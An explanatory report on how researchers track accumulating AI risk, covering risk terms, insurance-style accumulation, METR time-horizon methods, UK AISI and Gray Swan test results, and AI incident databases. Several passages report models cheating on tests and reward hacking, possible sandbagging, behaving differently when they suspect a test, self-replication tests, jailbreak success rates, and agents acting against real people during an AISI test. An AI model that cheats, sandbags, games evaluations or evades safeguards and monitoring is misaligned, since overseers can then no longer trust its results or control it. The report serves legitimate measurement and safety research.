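# How Researchers Track Where Risk Is Building Up in AI Development

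## What does it mean for AI risk to build up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm gradually as well as through a single dramatic failure. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, grow more capable every few months. More people and firms use them, some of their known flaws remain unfixed, and offices, hospitals and banks reorganize around them. Accumulating risk is risk that grows through many such developments over time, whether or not any single one is alarming. Researchers track it through tests of models, records of accidents, usage data and whatever companies disclose. Much of their vocabulary comes from older fields, chiefly product safety, disaster planning and insurance.

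### The basic terms

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people, and Ziosi and colleagues give this definition priority for advanced AI. Under ISO 31000, a late product launch is a risk to the company that planned it, so a company using that definition could record falling risk while people outside it face a growing risk of harm.

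The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the example of a medical chatbot with a 1% chance of giving wrong advice and an average liability claim of $500,000, which makes the expected cost $5,000 per consultation. A 50% chance of losing $10,000 has the same expected cost, but the two call for different preparation. Disaster planners distinguish extensive risk, which comes from frequent, minor events, from intensive risk, which comes from rarer, severe ones (PreventionWeb, *Understanding disaster risk*).

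A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm. The amount of harm also depends on exposure, which is how many people, systems or institutions the harm could reach, and vulnerability, which is how badly it would hurt them. A chemical plant that might explode is a greater risk in a crowded city than in a desert. With AI, the hazard might be a coding assistant that occasionally deletes the wrong files. Exposure is then the number of people who let it work on their machines, and those without backups are more vulnerable. Risk can rise through any of the three, so a developer who studies only the assistant will miss changes in exposure and vulnerability.

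An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's wider category, "AI hazard", covers any event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. Near misses are valuable because they expose a weakness before it causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore includes near-miss reporting among the design questions it draws from nine case studies in safety-critical industries.

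An indicator is a measurable quantity, such as the number of tasks people hand to AI each month, that researchers track because they think it changes with a risk. A periodic assessment is a report on the state of AI risk, issued at intervals and based on the evidence available at a cut-off date.

### Stock and flow

A stock is the amount that has built up by a given date, and a flow is the amount added or removed each month. Suppose a company knows of 1,000 unrepaired flaws in its AI products, learns of 300 more every month and repairs 200. After a year the backlog is 2,200. If better engineering then cuts new flaws by a sixth, to 250 a month, the backlog still grows by 50 a month.

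Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI risk to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor but the total in the atmosphere keeps rising. Readers of a chart of AI problems therefore need to know whether it shows new problems or the accumulated total, because the number of new problems can fall in a year when the overall danger grows.

Only some harms last long enough to accumulate. A thief still has a stolen password after the theft, and a faulty line of code stays in the program until somebody removes it. By contrast, if a chatbot gives the wrong time for a train, the damage ends when the passenger catches the next one.

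### Four ways risk accumulates

A model's capabilities can outgrow its safeguards even if nobody weakens them. Bengio and colleagues describe an example from regulation. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also raise a model's abilities by using more computing power later, while it works on an answer, and a training threshold does not count that. The unchanged rule then covers less of what it was meant to cover. Rewriting it is slow because major legislation usually takes years, and the best models improve from month to month in the meantime.

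Total risk can grow as use spreads, even if each use becomes safer. An AI agent carries out tasks of many steps, such as booking travel or repairing software, with little supervision. Suppose people run one million agent sessions in a month and a serious fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000, for a total of 100 serious faults. Later, the developer cuts the rate to 1 in 100,000, but people run fifty million sessions a month, so 500 serious faults occur. If the average fault does as much damage as before, the total harm is five times greater, even though each session is ten times safer.

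| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a month | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Serious faults | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Faults a month | 100 | 500 |

To hold the total at 100, the developer would have had to reach 1 fault in 500,000 sessions, because the total stays level only if safety improves as fast as use grows. Both descriptions of the later month are true. A customer deciding whether to use the agent cares about the rate, while a hospital system or an insurer that has to deal with the consequences cares about the count. The example also assumes constant severity, which is optimistic because people tend to hand over more important tasks as they come to trust a system. If the average fault became twice as harmful, total harm would be ten times the old figure.

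Finding a flaw in an AI system does not lower risk until someone fixes it, and known flaws can stay unfixed. Bengio and colleagues point out that fixing a system already in use disrupts the work of everyone who relies on it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), other people can copy and alter the model, and the developer's later fixes may not reach those copies. Meanwhile, more people learn how to exploit the flaw, even though the flaw may not change.

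Finally, society can come to depend on AI systems it cannot easily replace. When a firm first adopts an AI system, it still has the staff and procedures to work without it, but a few years later it may have neither. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe "point of no return dynamics," in which AI becomes harder to roll back as it spreads through an economy. This risk is easy to overlook because it can grow without anything going wrong. For example, an outage that would once have delayed work for an afternoon now stops the business, even though outages are no more common than before.

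### What insurers mean by accumulation

Insurers worried about dependence between risks long before AI, and they call one form of it "accumulation." The reinsurer Hannover Re's glossary defines an accumulation loss as the sum of the losses that many policyholders suffer from the same event, such as a windstorm or an earthquake. Munich Re's *Why insurers must own their view of risk* describes how accumulation turns a seemingly diversified set of policies into a concentrated exposure.

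Suppose an insurer holds 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance in any year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $10 million, and will see more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 customers rely on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that they all claim if it fails and none do otherwise. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a thousand claims, costing $1 billion, in the other. Because recent years would usually show no claims, an insurer that judged the risk by them would think these policies were very safe.

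A mild example from computing is the Amazon Web Services outage of November 2020, which took down a number of websites and online services. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) cites the outage and warns that a successful attack on such a provider could interrupt a great many businesses at once. A small number of AI models similarly underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can appear in all the products built on it. Bengio and colleagues note that separately built models can share vulnerabilities, so buying from different developers may protect a customer less than it seems to.

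To insurers, risk builds up when one event could cause many losses, whereas in everyday use the phrase means that risk is added bit by bit over time. Both meanings apply when customers sign up one by one with the same supplier, each making a sensible choice, until its failure would hurt all of them at once.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh applies the idea of gradual build-up to existential risk, the threat of human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Writers on AI have mostly imagined such a catastrophe as one abrupt event, in which developers build a machine far more intelligent than people and it pursues some goal at humanity's expense. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover,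 until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights have each done damage, but none has caused an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that AI had already made unstable, and populations that have stopped trusting what they read cannot organise a response. This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it. It does show that a combination of AI harms can't be ruled out as an existential risk just because none of them is existential alone.

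*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) presents a related view, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work, without the need for a sudden catastrophe. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 account of a slow "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) looks at the smaller scale of everyday use, where harm may develop through repetition and feedback without any single event that clearly breaks a requirement.

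The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses financial crises to explain why nobody might stop a gradual build-up of risk early. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble alarmed no one and didn't lead to stricter regulation. Eventually reserves fell so far that the system could no longer absorb a shock. Vredenburgh also argues that the precautionary principle can miss this kind of risk. It tells policymakers to avoid choices with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, but each decision to build or release one more AI system adds too little risk for the principle to apply. If every release carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, no single release would look reckless, but the chance of at least one disaster after 500 releases would be about 39%.

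Cappelen and colleagues reply that the principle, ideally applied, would still require a halt at some point, because the total risk must eventually exceed whatever level it allows. They would also count against each year's development that it makes the next year's more likely. This reasoning seems logically right. But they concede that it may be hard in practice to tell when that point has arrived, and this difficulty was most of Vredenburgh's worry.

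The most serious objection to treating gradual harms as one risk is that they may not add up. Fake videos, lost jobs and insecure software have different causes and remedies, and adding them together assumes that they reinforce one another. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises this objection against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, Jedlička argues, people notice what is happening and organise, resist and fight over new technology, which can slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička concludes that nobody can predict the future by extending current trends. The outcome could still be bad, because the conflict could itself be sudden and violent.

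This is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries and who holds that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage mounts. But she asserts this decline more than she demonstrates it. She also considers the complaint that such a tangled process may be impossible to track. She answers that its complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but leaves open which early warning signs to look for. The objection therefore succeeds against any single running total of AI harm. It is much weaker against tracking each stock separately, provided that researchers count what reduces it (repairs, withdrawn products, public resistance) as carefully as what adds to it, and look for evidence that one harm worsens another before assuming so.

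### Who holds the evidence

When risk builds up gradually, it is hard for policymakers to decide when to act. If they act on weak evidence, their rules may be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this "evidence dilemma" in the context of sudden leaps in capability, but slow accumulation creates the same dilemma because risk keeps growing while policymakers wait.

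The evidence is also scattered. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. The leading companies also run models more capable than any they have released. But even these companies lose track of a model once other firms have built it into products across many industries.

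Users see only individual cases. In the later month of the agent example, 1 in 100,000 sessions had a serious fault. At that rate, a firm that runs 10,000 sessions a year should expect a serious fault about once a decade. Its staff, like those of nearly every other customer, could truthfully call the agent reliable even though there were 500 serious faults across all customers that month.

Independent researchers can compare models from rival companies, which no developer is well placed to do impartially. But they seldom have the access they need, and they cannot build a leading model of their own to study because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Several governments have begun to require reports from companies, but some public institutions lack the technical staff to understand them.

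Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophes use different terms and methods, so risks can build up unnoticed between the two groups. She proposes a network of organizations that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators do. Without such a network, a developer may have the log of a faulty session without knowing that anyone was hurt, while the hospital that treated the patient has no reason to suspect the software.

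## What do tests of AI models reveal about growing risk?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Testers might ask a model to repair a program, find a security hole or plan a laboratory experiment, and count how often it succeeds. One score describes only one model at one time, so testers give the same tasks to each new model and plot the scores against release dates to see whether abilities are growing, and how fast.

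The comparison works only if the tasks and test conditions stay the same. Conditions include the tools a model may use, its computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On one set of software engineering tasks in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. A tester who switched scaffolds between two models could have recorded a large gain in ability when the models barely differed.

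### How to calculate a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unit it uses, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. This is easier to interpret than a score of 70% on an unfamiliar test, because most people have some idea of what an hour's work is.

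METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where reliable timings are missing, METR uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.

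Each model then makes six separate attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from one hour to two.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. Suppose that the fitted curve for some model is:

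log-odds of success = 6 − log₂(task length in minutes)

At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. The base-2 logarithm of the task length must then be 6, so the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The base-2 logarithm of the task length is therefore 6 − 1.39 = 4.61, and the 80% horizon is about 25 minutes.

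| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 32 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | −1 | 27% |
| 256 minutes | −2 | 12% |

The relevant horizon depends on the risk. A hospital might want 99% reliability, and on this curve the 99% horizon is under three minutes. An attacker who can easily try again might accept one success in ten, and the 10% horizon is almost five hours. METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

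Real curves tend to be flatter than the one in the example. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report that a forum user collected in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The 50% horizon was therefore about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with 2.6 times in the example. Kwa and colleagues found a typical ratio of about five.

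METR's method doesn't support the claim that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, observes that engineers and businesspeople have shared METR's graph widely, often to suggest this. A two-hour horizon describes how hard tasks are, measured by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster. METR's human testers are also new to each problem, like a new hire, so an employee who knew the project would often need less time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task, either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

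### How firm the trend is

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, slightly more than tripling each year. Growth since 2024 has been faster, but the exact pace depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates for the same models using a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the yearly growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

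Comparing an old figure with a new one can therefore overstate growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested on the enlarged set. Compared with GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes, that looks like fivefold growth in half a year. If GPT-5's figure is raised by the 55% that the new tasks added, the growth is about 3.4-fold.

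The rate of growth seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratios between models' horizons, and so the growth rate, would be right. The trend could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

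A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Within the easier range, a small improvement in a model could look like a burst of progress on a graph.

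Saturation, when the best models pass nearly all of a test, is a worse problem. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. The 95% confidence interval around Cotra's 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis matter more too. When METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. In May, METR added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

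### METR's November 2026 results

METR responded by adding harder tasks. On November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of results. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The exponential growth continued on work that software can check.

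Models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Judgment is hard to train and to track because computers can't easily check it. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its successes. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Automatic checking also makes tests cheap to run and repeat, so the skills that are easiest to measure tend to improve fastest. For open-ended work, testers need people to grade each answer, and the graders may disagree. Matt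 Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The update also uses a capability index, the MCI. An index of this kind generally uses records of which models passed which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, so a model with ability 3 has an 88% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1. The time horizon uses nearly the same equation, but replaces the estimated difficulty with the time humans take to do the task. Because the index doesn't need human times, testers can include tasks that nobody has timed and keep comparing models after the timed tasks have become too easy. However, an ability of 3 has no meaning outside the index.

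Analysts sometimes convert an index back into hours, but the resulting time horizons can be far too long for everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with data from two companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index.

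These comparisons are a strong reason not to use the horizon to forecast which jobs AI will take. They are a weaker reason not to use it as an indicator of danger, because some dangerous work resembles the tests more than office work does. An intruder, for example, can usually tell at once whether a break-in succeeded, and doesn't need to satisfy a manager. The gap should make researchers cautious about how long a task AI can handle in practice, but the trend is still upward.

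METR is also trying measures that don't depend on the length of a task. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours of active work to speed up the same program. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design measures what people and AI achieve together, which is closer to how most research happens. METR has separately examined AI's effect on research inside Anthropic, with access to confidential evidence.

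### The UK government's test series

METR's main graph tracks one broad skill, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers several dangers, using tests of more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. The tests include automatically graded questions, long written tasks, agent tasks and studies of human users. AISI ran each task ten times per model unless the report notes otherwise. Its charts show the best result any tested model has achieved so far, so the lines never fall, even when a newer model does worse.

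In cybersecurity, the best models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. AISI also used METR's method and found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling at least every eight months, rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

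AISI compared models with PhD-level experts on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38% on average. In 2022, models scored about 40% below that average, or roughly 23% of the available marks. By 2025 they scored about 60% above it, or roughly 61%, so they still missed more than a third of the marks.

Even an expert-level score on a written test is only indirect evidence of danger. AISI gathered more direct evidence by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who used only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%. The study tested only written plans, and carrying one out also requires materials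 and practical skill.

AISI also tests abilities that a model would need to escape human control. The success rate on its simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting this unprompted.

Safeguards also improved over the same period, though unevenly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that getting past one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort as getting past the other's, but it found weaknesses in every system it tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and more than a year of rapid development has followed. If the eight-month doubling had continued, the one-hour cyber horizon of mid-2025 would be over four hours by December 2026. This figure only extends the earlier trend, and AISI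 warns against using its report as a forecast.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides more current figures on safeguards and behavior. The AI security company updates this public record of safety tests as developers release new models. By early December 2026, it held reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself and keeps the questions private so that developers don't end up training models on them.

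Two of the benchmarks test whether a model will help with chemical and biological weapons. Testers try to get past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are messages written to obtain help that the model should refuse. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A third benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. A lower score is better on all three benchmarks.

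| Model (November 2026) | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A success rate per attempt can make safeguards look stronger than they are against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance of success on each would give about even odds of at least one success in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because people can improve their odds by learning from failures, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account.

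Gray Swan finds new attacks by running public competitions with cash prizes. In one that ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Of these, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, and about a quarter of the participants had at least one success. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. These competitions are useful for discovering weaknesses. They are poor for tracking trends because both the attackers and the models change each time, so the fixed benchmarks are better for that purpose.

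The tracker measures how often safeguards fail, but the danger also depends on what a model can do once they fail. A weak model that gives bad advice after every jailbreak may be less dangerous than an expert one whose safeguards fail once in a hundred attempts. Researchers therefore need to read the tracker alongside capability tests such as AISI's.

### When scores mislead

Low scores can reflect a weak test setup. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, since they might do better with a better scaffold or more computing power. METR tries to reduce this problem by adjusting its scaffold for each model on a small practice set before the main test. It also checks whether the model had enough budget to finish. A fixed setup keeps conditions constant but may handicap a new model. If testers tune the setup each time, part of the measured growth may come from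 better tuning. Reporting results from both setups would separate the two effects but require more tests.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of model releases and the rising cost of computing had left evaluators short of time and money by July 2026. A METR time-horizon test typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break and people must review suspicious runs. After its May update, METR's page still had no time horizons for several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model may therefore be missing from METR's graph because of a shortage of staff.

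A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged sandbagging unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything in the model's development could make the results misleading, though this check depends on the developer's honesty. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes both steps and adds that the approach will need considerable work as models improve.

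Cheating can raise or lower a model's test score. AISI looked for it in cyber tests, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text within set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cheating rates of five models, over 475 runs each, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time.

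Suppose a model reaches the goal in 60 of 100 runs and cheats in 12 of those. Counting all 60 as successes overstates what it can do within the rules, but counting only 48 may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the other 12 without cheating. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before it finalizes the scores. Testers also learn from the cheating itself, because an agent that breaks a test's rules may break an employer's rules too.

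Cheating rates from different tests don't form a trend. AISI measured 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Gray Swan measured 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. AISI used cyber challenges and Gray Swan used ordinary tasks, which could account for the whole difference, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem. Rates within Gray Swan's benchmark can be compared fairly, and there Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, compared with 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

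Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. It causes the most trouble for tests of conduct, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not do so in ordinary use.

Suppose that a model showed suspicion that it was being tested in 475 of 500 test runs, or 95%. If it behaved well in all 500 and testers counted every run, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of bad behavior was below about 0.6%. If only the 25 runs without suspicion are informative, they could conclude only that the rate was below about 11%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model could have had suspicions it didn't express. But suspicion doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse without it. To find out, testers have to compare its behavior in more and less realistic settings.

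More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it also tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October 1 it had resumed most of its testing. Live monitoring helps only if monitors can catch bad behavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

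## What do records of AI incidents show, and what do they miss?

Incident records cover what has gone wrong in ordinary use, outside the conditions that testers choose, including failures nobody thought to test for. The best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The first two collect cases, but MIT's tracker only sorts entries from the AI Incident Database, so it can't independently confirm what that database shows.

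### How the records are made

The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting incidents they have read about. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article about an incident by chance and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts. If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could drop even if AI caused harm just as often.

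*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. A chatbot's false answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it. When deciding what to record, editors look for a specific event and adequate evidence, and they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

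If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the database counts the event as a near harm. It usually excludes cases where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. This rule keeps the database manageable but leaves out useful warnings. A safeguard that activated 50 times last month is more worrying than one that activated twice, but the database would normally record none of these activations.

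Editors group articles about the same event under a single entry, along with later lawsuits and official findings. They may also give a coordinated campaign its own entry and list notable events within it separately, so some harm can appear twice. The only severity requirement is that the harm go beyond ordinary inconvenience. The database hosts several schemes for classifying causes and harms, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

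By the end of July 2026, entry numbers had reached 1618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July, 37% more than the 108 that Atherton listed for November to January. But at least 15 of the later entries concern Kosovo. After seeing reports of fake election videos there, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. Without those 15 entries, the rise would have been 23%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

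The OECD's monitor finds cases with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models check about 1,000 AI-related events daily and label each one an incident, a hazard or neither. They then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential harm. A model also rates severity, using the top three articles.

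To catch duplicates, the software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether they describe the same event. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit months later may appear as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, the monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The same cleaning reduced eight entries for 2024 to one.

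A single entry can also cover many people. In the AI Incident Database, the same search matched 12 entries for 2025. Two of them involved so many users that the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

By mid-September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from the method. Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in the year that more than a third of the monitor's entries were hazards. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this could mean that journalists are writing more about AI. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing while coverage of others comes and goes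 or declines. These trends measure media attention, which may or may not follow actual harm.

The MIT tracker tries to make the database's entries comparable by using language models to classify 1,600 of them by cause, type of risk and harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. The initiative finds that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. But fake videos are easy for reporters to find and show, so their true share may be smaller.

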